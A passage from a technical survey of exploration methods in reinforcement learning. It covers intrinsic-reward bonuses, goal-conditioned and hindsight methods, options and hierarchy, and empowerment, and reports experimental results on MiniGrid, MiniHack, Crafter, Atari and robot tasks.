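- MiniHack has smaller tasks built from NetHack, such as getting past lava or using a magical object.
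- Crafter is a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, in which the player finds food, makes tools and fights monsters.

### Rewarding change

Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, proposed paying the agent for changing its surroundings. Their method uses an encoder trained much like ICM's, but it rewards the distance between the features before and after an action instead of the prediction error:

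i = ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ / √N_ep(s′)

Here N_ep(s′) is the number of times the agent has been in s′ during the current episode. The count reduces the reward for repeat visits, so the hundredth visit to a state earns a tenth as much as the first. Otherwise, the agent could keep collecting reward by opening and closing the same door forever.

Prediction error shrinks once the model has learned how doors work. RIDE's bonus lasts through long training and carries over to new maps because opening a door changes the features however often the agent has done it before.

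To compare methods without the influence of task reward, Raileanu and Rocktäschel trained agents for 50 million frames on intrinsic reward alone. The agents had 200 steps per episode in a MiniGrid maze with ten rooms. These are the farthest rooms they reached:

| Method | Same maze every episode | New maze every episode |
|---|---|---|
| RIDE | 10th | 10th |
| Lifetime counts | 9th | 4th |
| RND | 9th | 3rd |
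| ICM | 6th | 2nd |

In a similar maze with seven rooms, RIDE gave 2.7 times as much intrinsic reward for opening a door as for moving forward, and about seven times as much as for turning. RND and ICM rewarded all of these actions nearly equally. When the researchers restored the task reward, RIDE solved some MiniGrid tasks on which the other methods had found no reward after 100 million frames. Large changes are not always useful, and Raileanu and Rocktäschel suggest that future methods should distinguish desirable effects from undesirable ones.

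### Rewarding the step into unfamiliar ground

RND can lead an agent to pursue one new area for a long time and neglect others. *BeBold* (2020) addresses this with a bonus for crossing from familiar to unfamiliar ground. In terms of lifetime counts, the bonus is

max(1/N(s′) − 1/N(s), 0)

A step from a state with 100 visits to one with a single visit earns 0.99. A step between two new states or two familiar ones earns nothing.

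If the counts fall steadily along a route, the terms in between cancel and the bonuses add up to 1/N(end) − 1/N(start). A long route and a short one therefore earn about the same if they end in equally new places, which encourages the agent to push outward in all directions. Potential-based rewards cancel in the same way, but they penalize the agent for going back. This method has no such penalty, so the agent could collect the bonus repeatedly by crossing the same boundary. The method prevents this by giving the bonus only for the first visit to a state in each episode.

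NovelD, the later version, replaces the inverse counts with RND's prediction error:

i = max(RND(s′) − α RND(s), 0) if s′ is new in this episode, and 0 otherwise

The constant α sets how much the familiarity of the previous state matters. *BeBold* reports solving twelve of the hardest MiniGrid tasks within 120 million steps, while the best earlier method solved half of them.

ENTINEX, the method in *Explore Beyond the Boundary Using Entropic Information* (2026), searches for the boundary by comparing the actions available in a state. It turns the expected novelty of each action's outcome into a probability and rewards states where these probabilities have low entropy. If a state has four actions that lead to equally novel places, the entropy is 2 bits. Near the boundary, one action may lead somewhere far more novel than the others, and the entropy falls towards zero.

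### An ellipse that starts again

RIDE and NovelD both include an episodic count, which their designers described as a way to keep the agent from going back and forth. In *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022) removed the count from these two methods and a related one, AGAC, and all three failed to learn on MiniGrid.

The count's usefulness also depends on which features of the observation are counted. MiniHack's observations include a step counter, so no two observations in an episode are identical and N_ep is always 1, which is why standard NovelD failed. A version that counted only the agent's position did very well on navigation tasks but failed every task that required using objects. A version that counted the game's text messages, such as "the door opens", had roughly the opposite strengths.

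The remedy of Henaff and colleagues, called E3B, applies the elliptical bonus from the theory of linear MDPs to a single episode:

i = φ(s)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(s)

C is the matrix Λ from that theory, computed only from the earlier states in the episode, and λ is the small constant added to its diagonal. The features φ are trained with an inverse model, so they can leave out a step counter, which doesn't help identify the agent's action.

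With two features and λ = 0.1, if the agent has seen the vector (1, 0) a hundred times and (0, 1) once, another (1, 0) earns a bonus of 0.01 and another (0, 1) earns 0.91. A vector of the same length halfway between them earns 0.46, although the agent has never seen it. With a separate feature for every state, the bonus is approximately 1/N_ep. This fades faster than the 1/√N bonus from the theory, but C is reset every episode.

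On 16 MiniHack tasks, E3B clearly outperformed RND, ICM, RIDE and every version of NovelD overall, using the same settings for every task. It did worse with random features or when C covered the agent's whole lifetime. In Habitat, a simulator with photorealistic indoor spaces, E3B agents trained without task reward revealed more of unfamiliar buildings than ICM, RND or NovelD agents.

These results depended on some help from the researchers. No method solved the seven MiniHack tasks about using objects until Henaff and colleagues removed the irrelevant actions from the usual 78. With the full set, agents collected bonuses for new messages by trying to pay shopkeepers who weren't there or attacking thin air. An inverse model doesn't filter out such messages because the agent's own actions cause them, which is also why ICM didn't filter out the noisy TV.

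### Novel in this episode, or novel in a lifetime?

Resetting the bonus each episode can also be a mistake. Suppose a fixed map has ten corridors, only one has a reward at the end, and an episode is just long enough to walk down one. The agent earns the same episodic bonus in every corridor, so it has no reason to switch and has a one-in-ten chance of settling on the right one. A lifetime bonus runs out in each corridor the agent visits, so the agent eventually tries them all.

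Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, compared the two kinds of bonus on MiniHack tasks. Their lifetime bonus was 1/√N, and their episodic bonus was 1 for the first visit in an episode and 0 afterwards. The table gives the average reward, which was close to 0 on every task without a bonus:

| Task | Number of maps | What the agent counts | Lifetime bonus | Episodic bonus | Product of the two |
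|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom | 1 | Positions | 0.99 | 0.83 | – |
| MultiRoom | 3 | Positions | 0.59 | 0.92 | – |
| MultiRoom | 5 | Positions | 0.23 | 0.98 | – |
| MultiRoom | 10 | Positions | 0.02 | 0.78 | – |
| MultiRoom | Unlimited | Positions | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| MultiRoom | Unlimited | Messages | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| KeyRoom | Unlimited | Messages | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Corridors | 1 | Positions | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.91 |

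When the agent counted positions, the lifetime bonus worked less well with as few as three maps and failed completely with an unlimited number. Counting messages instead raised scores on unlimited maps to near-perfect. The lifetime bonus therefore depends on whether the things the agent counts keep their value from one episode to the next.

The 2023 study defines the value of a feature (a position or a message) in each map as the lowest optimal value of any reachable state with that feature. The message that a door has opened signals progress on every map, so its value hardly changes, but the value of a position changes a lot because the goal moves. A lifetime bonus sends the agent through the features one after another and gives it little reason to return. If a position becomes valuable only on a later map, the agent may already have used up its bonus there. An episodic bonus encourages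 the agent to cover all the features in every episode, which works if the episode is long enough.

The same pattern appeared with images. On Montezuma's Revenge, which never changes, RND did well and E3B did poorly, and in Habitat the results were reversed. Multiplying their bonuses nearly matched RND on Montezuma's Revenge and scored between the two methods in Habitat. On the 16 MiniHack tasks, multiplying E3B's bonus by RND's or NovelD's substantially improved the median score, but adding them did not meaningfully improve it. One likely reason is that the lifetime bonus shrinks during training and the episodic bonus does not, so their sum comes to depend almost entirely on the episodic bonus. Never Give Up also multiplies its two kinds of novelty, although its episodic bonus worked poorly on MiniHack.

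### From MiniHack to whole games

Success on MiniHack did not carry over to the full NetHack game, which takes many thousands of steps and ends for good when the player dies. In the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack competition, handwritten bots beat the learned agents, and no entry finished the game. In BALROG, a 2024 benchmark of language models on games, the best model averaged only about 1.5% progress through NetHack.

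Language models have improved greatly since then. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) placed four agents in a newly generated world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy. The agents shared notes, wrote 2,783 programs to control their characters, and won after 27 hours and 14 minutes without a novelty bonus.

We can infer little about NetHack from this result, because the Minecraft agents died 605 times and could continue in the same world each time, so what they had learned about where places and resources were stayed useful. In NetHack, each death would have meant starting again in a new dungeon.

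### Adults, children and agents in Crafter

People explore new worlds without any training on thousands of similar ones. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, had 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 play Crafter for up to 20 minutes, with no stated goal and no visible score. They then measured how many achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, each player reached, and compared this progress with three quantities:

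- Entropy measures how evenly a player's experience is spread over different states. It is −Σ p(s) log p(s), where p(s) is the share of time spent in state s.
- Information gain here means the growth of log(1 + N), where N counts how often the player has tried an action in a state. The first try adds 0.69 and the tenth adds 0.10. The study averages this over all the player's actions.
- Empowerment measures how much control the player's actions give over the next state. If four actions lead reliably to four different outcomes, it is 2 bits, and if no action has any effect, it is 0. The study adds this up over all states.

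Adults with higher values on any of the three measures reached more achievements. For children, entropy and empowerment correlated with overall progress, but information gain did not. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that children tried many actions that had no effect, which raised their information gain without helping them progress. The link with information gain is also the least certain for adults, because *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same study, did not find one. Entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. This suggests that entropy may be a better guide early on and empowerment a better one later.

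The correlations do not show that people seek any of these quantities. The study counts the player's inventory as part of the state, so making a new tool automatically produces new states, and progress itself can raise entropy and empowerment.

The researchers also trained agents on Crafter for a million steps each, about 370 times as many actions as the average adult took. Adults still explored more on every measure than agents trained with NovelD or with APT, a reward based on entropy. NovelD agents did about as well as children, except that they covered less of the map. APT agents did worse than the other trained agents even on entropy, possibly because they pursued meaningless variation in their observations. Agents rewarded for each achievement matched adults on the average number of achievements per episode, so the learning algorithm could do better than it did with the intrinsic rewards.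 The study included no agent trained on empowerment because calculating it at this scale required too much computing power.

Ten children talked to themselves often enough for their speech to be analysed. Those who more often stated a goal, such as "I need to mine some stuff", reached more achievements per episode, with a correlation of 0.80. Asking questions showed no such link. With so few children, it is unclear whether stating goals helped them explore or whether keener explorers stated more goals.

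## Can an agent explore by setting its own goals?

In the Crafter study, children who often stated a goal made more progress. To pursue goals, an agent needs a goal-conditioned policy, which takes both the state s and a goal g as inputs. The goal can be a whole state or part of one, such as the position of a box. The corresponding value function, Q(s, a, g), gives the expected return for taking action a in state s when the agent is trying to reach g. Tom Schaul and colleagues introduced these "universal" value functions in 2015 and showed that a single network can generalise to cases it has not trained on.

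The usual reward is −1 at every step until the agent reaches the goal and 0 when it gets there. Nobody has to design a reward for each goal, but the agent learns almost nothing until it first succeeds.

### Turning failures into successes

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gets around this by changing the goal after the episode. Its algorithm, HER, stores each episode twice, once with the original goal and once with the goal replaced by the state the agent ended in. The second copy is a success, and the agent can learn from it because the goal affected only which actions the agent chose, not what those actions did.

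Their first example is a row of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent has n steps to match a random target. With n = 40 there are about 1.1 trillion possible rows, and an episode passes through at most 41 of them. Until the agent has learned to use the goal, its chance of hitting the target is therefore at most about one in 27 billion per episode. An exploration bonus would not help much, because there are too many rows to visit.

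With relabelling, every episode contains a reward for reaching its substitute goal. The substitutes are also good practice for the real targets because they are almost as far away. An agent that makes 40 random flips ends up about 17 bits from its starting row on average, while a random target is about 20 bits away. Plain DQN solved the task only up to n = 13, but DQN with HER solved it up to n = 50. *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) applied the same idea to methods that adjust the policy's action probabilities directly. Those methods could learn the task with 8 bits without hindsight, and hindsight made learning stable and efficient with 16.

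Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box to a target, slide a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. DDPG, an actor-critic method for continuous actions, failed at all three tasks. Adding a count-based bonus brought some progress, but only on sliding. HER solved all three tasks almost perfectly, though sliding required a better choice of substitute goals, namely four or eight states that the agent reached later in the same episode. Simple shaped rewards based on the distance to the target failed on every task, with or without HER, and some agents learned not to touch the box at all. On a physical robot, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials, and in all five after retraining with noise in its observations.

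### What relabelling leaves out

HER reuses experience, but it doesn't choose where the agent goes, so the agent still has to come across the goal, or something similar, before it can learn to reach it. In *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested whether an agent with HER could learn to lift a box to increasing heights. Beyond some height, it could no longer learn the task in a reasonable time. If the box never leaves the table, every substitute goal is on the table too. For the same reason, the researchers in the original HER experiments began half the training episodes of the lifting task with the box already in the gripper, though they later found that mixing in some goals on the table also worked.

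Relabelling can also bias an agent's estimates when outcomes are random. Suppose an action leads to A or B with equal chance and then the episode ends. The original goal is also A or B with equal chance, and reaching it gives a reward of 1. Out of 100 episodes, about 50 have A as their original goal, and about 25 of those succeed. Relabelling adds another 50 or so episodes with goal A, all of them successes, because the algorithm chose A as the goal only when the agent had landed there. The agent now sees about 75 successes in 100 and values the action at 0.75 instead of 0.5. If it also has a slow but certain route to A, worth 0.7 after discounting, it will wrongly prefer the random action. Go-Explore's recordings had a similar weakness when they kept a lucky dash across the highway. The problem does not arise in the bit-flipping task because the outcomes of actions there are not random.

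### Goals at the edge of what the agent can do

An agent that chooses its own practice goals can start with easy ones and move on to harder ones. One approach is to pick goals of intermediate difficulty, which the agent reaches sometimes but not always. Goal GAN (Florensa et al., 2018) trains a network to generate such goals. Pitis and colleagues tested an adapted version that predicts the agent's chance of success. This version got a simulated four-legged robot through a U-shaped corridor but did not solve a 2-D maze. It tended to explore far in a few directions and ignore easier goals that could have opened up other paths.

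Another approach is to pick rare goals. Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019), in *Skew-Fit*, maximise the mutual information between the goal G and the state S that the agent reaches:

I(S; G) = H(G) − H(G | S)

The first term, the entropy of the goals, is high when the goals are varied. The second is low when the goal can be inferred from the final state, as it can if the agent reliably reaches its goals. To keep the goals varied, Skew-Fit fits a model q to the states seen so far and weights each state by q(s)^α, with α between −1 and 0. Suppose a robot has seen a door open in 1% of its images, and treat "open" and "closed" as two states. With α = 0, 1% of its goals show an open door. The share rises to 9% with α = −0.5 and to 50% with α = −1.

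Pong and colleagues prove that the goals eventually cover all valid states evenly, given unlimited data and a sufficiently well-behaved policy and model. They also trained a real robot arm from camera images with no task reward. It learned to open a door with 95% success in about five and a half hours. Without the weighting, the same system only started to open the door after five hours.

Covering everything evenly can be slow, however. In an explored square of 100 × 100 cells, only 4% lie on the edge, so evenly spread goals seldom take the agent there. MEGA (maximum entropy goal achievement), by Pitis and colleagues, tries to raise the entropy of all the goals the agent has achieved as quickly as possible. It samples 100 past goals, drops those that seem out of reach based on their Q-values, and picks the rarest of the rest. Once the agent reaches that goal, it acts more randomly, much as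 in Go-Explore. A variant called OMEGA gradually switches to the user's goals as the goals the agent has achieved begin to cover them.

Both versions solved the 2-D maze with almost 100 times less experience than the best earlier method and learned to stack two blocks without demonstrations. But the researchers had chosen what counted as a goal, which for stacking was only the positions of the two blocks. A noisy television would not distract such an agent, because the picture on the screen is not part of any goal. The agent could still pursue useless goals, though. After about 5 million steps, MEGA's stacking performance began to deteriorate because the agent was pursuing rare block positions off the edge of the table. Pitis and colleagues warn that an agent like this might set itself unsafe goals.

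### Goals from a world model

Skew-Fit and MEGA pick goals like those the agent has already reached. With a world model, an agent can also plan towards states it has never seen. *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues, 2021) describes LEXA (latent explorer achiever), which trains two policies inside a learned model. The explorer maximises ensemble disagreement, and the achiever practises reaching images picked at random from those the agent has seen. After training, a user can set a goal by showing the agent an image of the desired result.

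The achiever also needs a measure of how close it is to the goal. Mendonca and colleagues tried the predicted number of steps to the goal and the similarity between the model's features for the two states. These are the success rates on their test images:

| Tasks | LEXA, steps | LEXA, similarity | Skew-Fit | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen objects | 37.5% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
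| Blocks and bins | 69.4% | 45.8% | 15.8% | 35.4% |
| Four-legged robot poses | 31.4% | 56.1% | 5.5% | 22.5% |
| Two-legged robot poses | 36.7% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 40.0% |

Rewarding an agent for image similarity to the goal works for body poses, where the robot controls most of what the image shows. In the kitchen, an agent can make its image much more similar to the goal by moving its arm to the right place without touching the kettle. Counting the steps needed to reach the goal instead gives the arm less weight, because moving it takes little time.

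Better exploration explains only part of LEXA's advantage. Two other goal-reaching methods used the same explorer and still scored 0% in the kitchen. Skew-Fit also ran without a world model, so its low score can't be attributed to its choice of goals alone.

Hu, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning Goals for Exploration*, made a more controlled comparison by rebuilding Skew-Fit and MEGA on LEXA's world model. Their own method, PEG (planning exploratory goals), addresses two weaknesses of rare goals: the agent may fail to reach them, and they may turn out to be dead ends. PEG picks the goal g that maximises

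E[V^E(s_T)]

Here s_T is the state the agent ends up in after trying to reach g for T steps, and V^E is the exploration reward it can expect from there. PEG estimates this by trying out candidate goals in the world model with the agent's current policy. The best goal may be impossible to reach, since a goal only has to send the agent somewhere worth exploring. In one maze, PEG sometimes chose points inside a wall.

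On stacking three blocks, PEG succeeded about 30% of the time, while Skew-Fit, MEGA and LEXA stayed close to 0%. Halfway through training in the four-legged robot's maze, PEG had visited the farthest area about 68,000 times, compared with 3,000 for MEGA. On a walking task, an agent that explored without any goals did better than Skew-Fit and MEGA, so poorly chosen goals can be worse than none. All the test environments had deterministic transitions, which makes it easier to predict where a goal will lead.

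### A single hard goal

These methods all give the agent other goals to practise on before the hard ones. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) instead gave the agent the same hard goal in every episode. They expected the agent to explore badly, because its value estimates for a goal it has never reached are meaningless at first.

Their algorithm was contrastive reinforcement learning, which learns one vector φ(s, a) for a state and action and another vector ψ(g) for a possible future state. Training raises the product φ(s, a)·ψ(g) when g really did come later in the same episode, and lowers it when g comes from elsewhere in the data. The product then estimates

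log p(g | s, a) − log p(g)

or how much more likely the agent is to reach g after this action than g is in general. The policy chooses actions that make this number large. As in HER, the agent trains on many goals that it happened to reach, but it collects all its data while trying for the hard one.

The agent received no reward, demonstrations or exploration bonus, yet it learned to put a lid on a box, move a block between bins, insert a peg into a hole and get through a spiral maze. On average, the first success took from 3,197 attempts for the lid to 15,895 for the peg. Random actions never succeeded in 600,000 episodes of each robot task or 400,000 of the maze. The agent learned to move its hand, then to push the block, then to pick it up, all before it had placed the block correctly. Collecting data with a hand-designed range of easy to hard goals gave lower success rates.

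The effect depended on the algorithm. Other methods rarely reached the same goals, and contrastive learning also did poorly when one network replaced the two separate vectors. An agent given an impossible goal got stuck and left much of the maze unvisited, so this was not a good general way to explore. Liu and colleagues could not explain why their method worked.

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* offers an explanation. The agent behaves as if it received a reward of ψ(s)·ψ(g) in each state s, which is high for states whose vectors resemble the goal's. At the start, all the vectors are nearly the same, so every state resembles the goal. Training then pushes the vectors of visited states apart. A component that these vectors all share doesn't help distinguish them, and because the vectors have a fixed length, it leaves less length for the components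 that differ. Training therefore removes the part that the visited states share with the goal. Those states stop resembling the goal, and unvisited ones become more attractive by comparison. R-MAX similarly assumes the maximum reward everywhere until experience shows otherwise. When the agent reaches the goal, training makes the states along the successful route resemble it, and the agent starts to repeat that route.

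The researchers tested this by altering the vectors directly. When they gave a patch of a maze the goal's vector, the agent kept visiting the patch, even on its way to the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite vector, the agent avoided it and found another route. The agent explored in the same way in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle using a plain table of vectors, so this exploration doesn't require a neural network. A table with a separate number for every pair of states needed about 100 times as much experience, which suggests that the important factor is sharing a small number of dimensions between states. The study doesn't guarantee that the exploration is efficient, and in the worst case the agent might have to search every state.

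Distant goals remain hard for this approach. In *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, Park, Son and colleagues (2026) found that plain contrastive learning matched their method, C-Slerp, on towers of two cubes but fell behind as the towers grew. C-Slerp represents states as vectors on a sphere and places waypoints along the arc between the current state and the goal. If the two are 90° apart, two waypoints would lie at 30° and 60°. The full method also applies a learned rotation, because going from A to B can be harder than going back. It uses more waypoints for goals that seem farther away, and the agent aims for the farthest waypoint it estimates it can reach.

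C-Slerp learned to build towers of eight cubes by applying forces directly to the cubes, and towers of five with a gripper, without demonstrations or task rewards. On the eight-cube task, ICM and RND never reached the goal in a billion steps. Adjusting the number of waypoints was essential for this task, since versions of C-Slerp with a fixed number made little progress. Park and colleagues also tried a single fixed goal in two mazes, where C-Slerp had the highest success rate and most of the other methods never succeeded. They ran all these experiments in simulation, and the agent received exact positions instead of camera images.

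## Do reusable skills and longer actions help exploration?

A goal-conditioned policy commits an agent to one destination for many steps. An option is a more general form of commitment. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, give it three parts:

- an initiation set, which lists the states where the option may start
- a policy, which picks the actions while the option runs
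- a termination condition β(s), the probability that the option stops on reaching state s

One example is an option for opening a door. It can start wherever there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it stops when the door is open. An ordinary action counts as an option that always stops after one step, so an agent can choose between actions and options in the same way.

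### Why commitment carries an agent further

Suppose an agent in a long corridor steps left or right at random. Most of its steps cancel, so after T steps its typical distance from the start is only √T. If it instead holds each choice for k steps, it makes T/k independent choices, each worth k steps. Its typical distance is then

k × √(T/k) = √(kT)

which is √k times as far. After 400 steps, that is 20 cells for the agent that chooses afresh each time and 80 for one that holds each choice for 16 steps. To get 100 cells away, the first agent typically needs 10,000 steps, while an agent with k = 25 needs 400.

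Committing to a direction can also make the agent miss turns. With k = 25, it can change direction only every 25 cells, so it walks past a side passage at cell 7. The best k depends on the layout, which the agent doesn't know in advance.

Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020), in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, draw the duration of each exploratory action at random instead of choosing a single k. Their method, εz-greedy, works like epsilon-greedy, except that an exploring agent repeats its random action for n steps. The probability of n is proportional to 1/n², so 61% of exploratory actions last one step, 6.4% last at least 10 and 0.6% last at least 100. By comparison, in a grid with four directions, an agent that picks a new random direction at every step has a one in 262,144 chance of taking its next ten steps in the same direction.

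Dabney and colleagues compared this distribution with others on a chain of states where larger rewards lay farther away. If long repeats were too rare, the agent never reached the large rewards, and if they were too common, it hardly used what it had learned. Some biologists similarly model animal foraging as many short moves and a few very long ones.

On the 57 Atari games, they added εz-greedy to two agents, R2D2 and Rainbow. The human gap measures how far an agent falls short of human scores on average, so lower is better:

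| Agent | Exploration | Frames | Median score | Human gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | Standard | 30 billion | 1,644% | 0.102 |
| R2D2 | RND | 30 billion | 1,114% | 0.151 |
| R2D2 | Bootstrapped heads | 30 billion | 1,662% | 0.096 |
| R2D2 | εz-greedy | 30 billion | 1,777% | 0.077 |
| Rainbow | Epsilon-greedy | 200 million | 226% | 0.143 |
| Rainbow | CTS pseudo-counts | 200 million | 173% | 0.150 |
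| Rainbow | εz-greedy | 200 million | 230% | 0.130 |

RND and pseudo-counts often beat εz-greedy on the hardest games but lost much more on the rest, as Taïga and colleagues had found. Repeating actions, as εz-greedy does, gave a smaller benefit on the hardest games with almost no loss on the others.

εz-greedy relies on an action having much the same effect everywhere. On a 20-step lock where the same button is always right, a single random choice of button and duration opens the lock about once in 64 tries, compared with once in a million for random pressing. But if every code is equally likely, the average chance of opening the lock is no better than with random pressing, because repeating a button raises the chance of entering some codes and lowers the chance of entering others by the same total amount. Dabney and colleagues expect εz-greedy to do worse than epsilon-greedy on locks with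 a varying code, in grids full of mines, and in mazes that turn every few steps. An agent using it can also spend thousands of steps walking into a wall.

### Options that follow the shape of the environment

An agent can do better than repeating one action if it learns which states are far apart. *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (Machado, Bellemare and Bowling, 2017) treats the environment as a graph whose nodes are states, with links between states that are one action apart. The graph Laplacian is the matrix L = D − A, where A marks which states are linked and D holds each state's number of links. Each eigenvector e gives every state a number, and for the smallest eigenvalues these numbers change slowly between linked states.

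In a corridor of five cells, the first eigenvector that isn't constant is

0.95, 0.59, 0, −0.59, −0.95

and the next one is

0.81, −0.31, −1, −0.31, 0.81

An eigenoption is the policy that maximises the intrinsic reward e(s′) − e(s). Without discounting, these rewards add up to e at the final state minus e at the start, so the agent should go to the state where e is highest and stop there. The first eigenvector gives an option that walks to the left end, and reversing its signs gives one that walks to the right end. The second gives options that go to an end or to the middle. Later eigenvectors have more peaks, so their options are shorter.

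Machado and colleagues measured the benefit by diffusion time, the average number of steps between two random states for an agent that picks randomly among its actions and options. In three grid worlds, a large set of eigenoptions greatly reduced diffusion time, but using only the first few increased it. In a grid of four rooms, options that led only to doorways made exploration slower than having no options. An agent with four moves and four such options, choosing among all eight with equal probability, would have only a one in 1,024 chance of making ten single moves before an option took it back to a doorway. It would keep walking between doorways and seldom see the corners.

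This was surprising because doorways are good targets for planning. A planner can consider an option and ignore it, but an exploring agent that tries the option has to spend time where it leads. With only a few eigenoptions, the agent also sometimes earned less reward than with none, and it did best with 64.

Covering options aim at exploration more directly. Jinnai, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time*, try to reduce the cover time, the number of steps a random walk needs to visit every state. For a graph with n states, the expected cover time is at most about

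n² ln n / λ₂

where λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a normalised Laplacian. It is small when a narrow passage divides the graph. The algorithm finds the eigenvector for λ₂, adds options in both directions between the states with its highest and lowest values, and repeats the process on the new graph. In the corridor, the first pair of options would connect the two ends. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) describes the trade-off: covering options need many rounds of this process, while a single round can produce many eigenoptions.

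In the four-room grid, the expected cover time was 1,094.8 without options, 695.9 with eight eigenoptions and 672.0 with eight covering options. The covering options nearly tripled λ₂, which cuts the bound by almost two thirds, but the cover time fell by only 39%. Adding a link can increase the cover time, so the algorithm guarantees a better bound but not a shorter cover time. The analysis also counts each option as one step, however many actions it takes.

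The learning experiments are therefore better evidence. In a large maze with episodes of 10,000 steps, agents that discovered covering options as they learned found the goal reliably, while an agent limited to single actions never found it. Across the tasks, Jinnai and colleagues found that covering options did at least as well as eigenoptions.

### From grids to images

Both methods need a table of states, which isn't feasible when the states are game screens. Klissarov and Machado (2023), in *Deep Laplacian-based Options for Temporally-Extended Exploration*, instead train a neural network to approximate the eigenvectors. They train it to give consecutive states similar outputs and penalise outputs that duplicate one another. Without the penalty, the network could give every state the same number. According to *Inter-Agent Relative Representations for Multi-Agent Option Discovery* (2025),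 a 2024 method called ALLO made this kind of approximation less sensitive to its settings.

The deep covering eigenoptions (DCEO) algorithm learns the eigenvectors, the options and the main policy at the same time. When an epsilon-greedy agent would take a random action, DCEO sometimes runs an option instead, for ten steps on average. The options add nothing to the reward, so they can't change which policy is best.

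In small worlds that the agent saw as images, DCEO matched or beat RND and a bonus based on exact visit counts. Its advantage grew when the researchers moved the goal partway through training without telling the agent. By then a count-based bonus has largely faded, but options for crossing the map are still useful if the routes exist. DCEO kept its advantage even when the researchers also closed most of the passages between rooms. On two 3-D navigation tasks, it was the only method that consistently earned reward.

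On Montezuma's Revenge, DCEO reached 2,500 points within a few million steps. RND passed that score within the first 200 million steps of its original two-billion-step run. Klissarov and Machado did not have the resources to run DCEO for that long, so their result shows that DCEO improves quickly at first, but not that it reaches a higher final score than RND.

### Is it the hierarchy or the exploration?

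In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a high-level policy picks an option or a nearby goal every few steps, and a low-level policy carries it out. This could help learning in ways besides exploration. The high-level policy makes fewer decisions per episode, so information about a reward has to propagate back through fewer steps. It may also be easier to learn the value of "go two metres north" than the value of applying a force to one joint.

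Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, tested these explanations separately with a simulated four-legged robot. Its four tasks were to walk around a U-shaped corridor, push a block out of its way, push a block to a target, and push a block through a maze to a target. Hierarchical agents did well on all four, while ordinary agents made almost no progress.

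The researchers then trained an ordinary "shadow" agent alongside a hierarchical one. The shadow agent made a decision at every step and had no high-level policy, but 30% of its training data came from the hierarchical agent. It performed about as well as the hierarchical agent on three tasks and slightly worse on the fourth, provided that each update used the rewards from several steps. If hierarchy mainly made learning easier, the shadow agent should have failed. An ordinary agent with such updates but without the hierarchical agent's data did fail, so the shadow agent's success depended on that data.

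They also tried to get equally good data without a hierarchy:

- Explore & Exploit has one policy that seeks the task reward and another that walks towards random goals. Every few steps, the agent picks the goal-seeking policy with probability 0.2 and the reward-seeking one otherwise.
- Switching Ensemble has five policies that all seek the task reward. The agent switches to a random one every few steps, much as Bootstrapped DQN picks a new head for each episode.

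Each method matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks. Switching at every step was almost always worse, so the benefit depended on switching less often. Nachum and colleagues conclude that hierarchy helped on these tasks mostly by improving exploration. They tested only a few designs on four related tasks and did not test whether skills learned on one task help on another, which is a main reason for wanting reusable skills. They also gave the agents goals as positions on the floor, so the agents did not have to discover what kind of movement matters.

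A hierarchy doesn't by itself make an agent seek new places. McClinton, Levy and Konidaris (2021), in *HAC Explore*, point out that the hierarchical method HAC succeeded partly because episodes could start anywhere, including near the goal. They removed these helpful starts and gave the top level an extra policy whose target is any state where RND's prediction error is above a threshold. The lower levels divide the path to the target into shorter segments. RND's predictor stays fixed for a batch of episodes, so the targets don't change while the policy learns to reach them. The combination beat both HAC and RND on simulated robot tasks with distant goals, including one that takes more than 1,000 actions.

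### Influence as a reward

All these options help an agent move around, but a robot might also need to jump, grasp or turn over. Researchers have tried to find such skills by rewarding an agent for its influence on what happens next. Empowerment measures this influence with mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In state s, it is

max I(A; S′ | s), where I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

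A is the action and S′ is the next state. The maximum is over all probability distributions over actions. The first entropy is high if many different states can follow, and the second is low if the agent can predict which state each action will produce. If four moves each lead reliably to a different cell, empowerment is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If every move instead sends the agent to one of those four cells at random, empowerment is 2 − 2 = 0 bits. A noisy television therefore provides no empowerment.

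Influence may take more than one step to appear. Belikov gives the example of a machine that shows 0 after the first button press and, after the second, shows whether the two presses differed. The first press has no immediate effect, and if it was chosen by a coin toss that the agent has forgotten, the second press alone doesn't predict the display either. The two presses together determine the display completely, which is 1 bit of influence that adding up the influence of single actions would miss.

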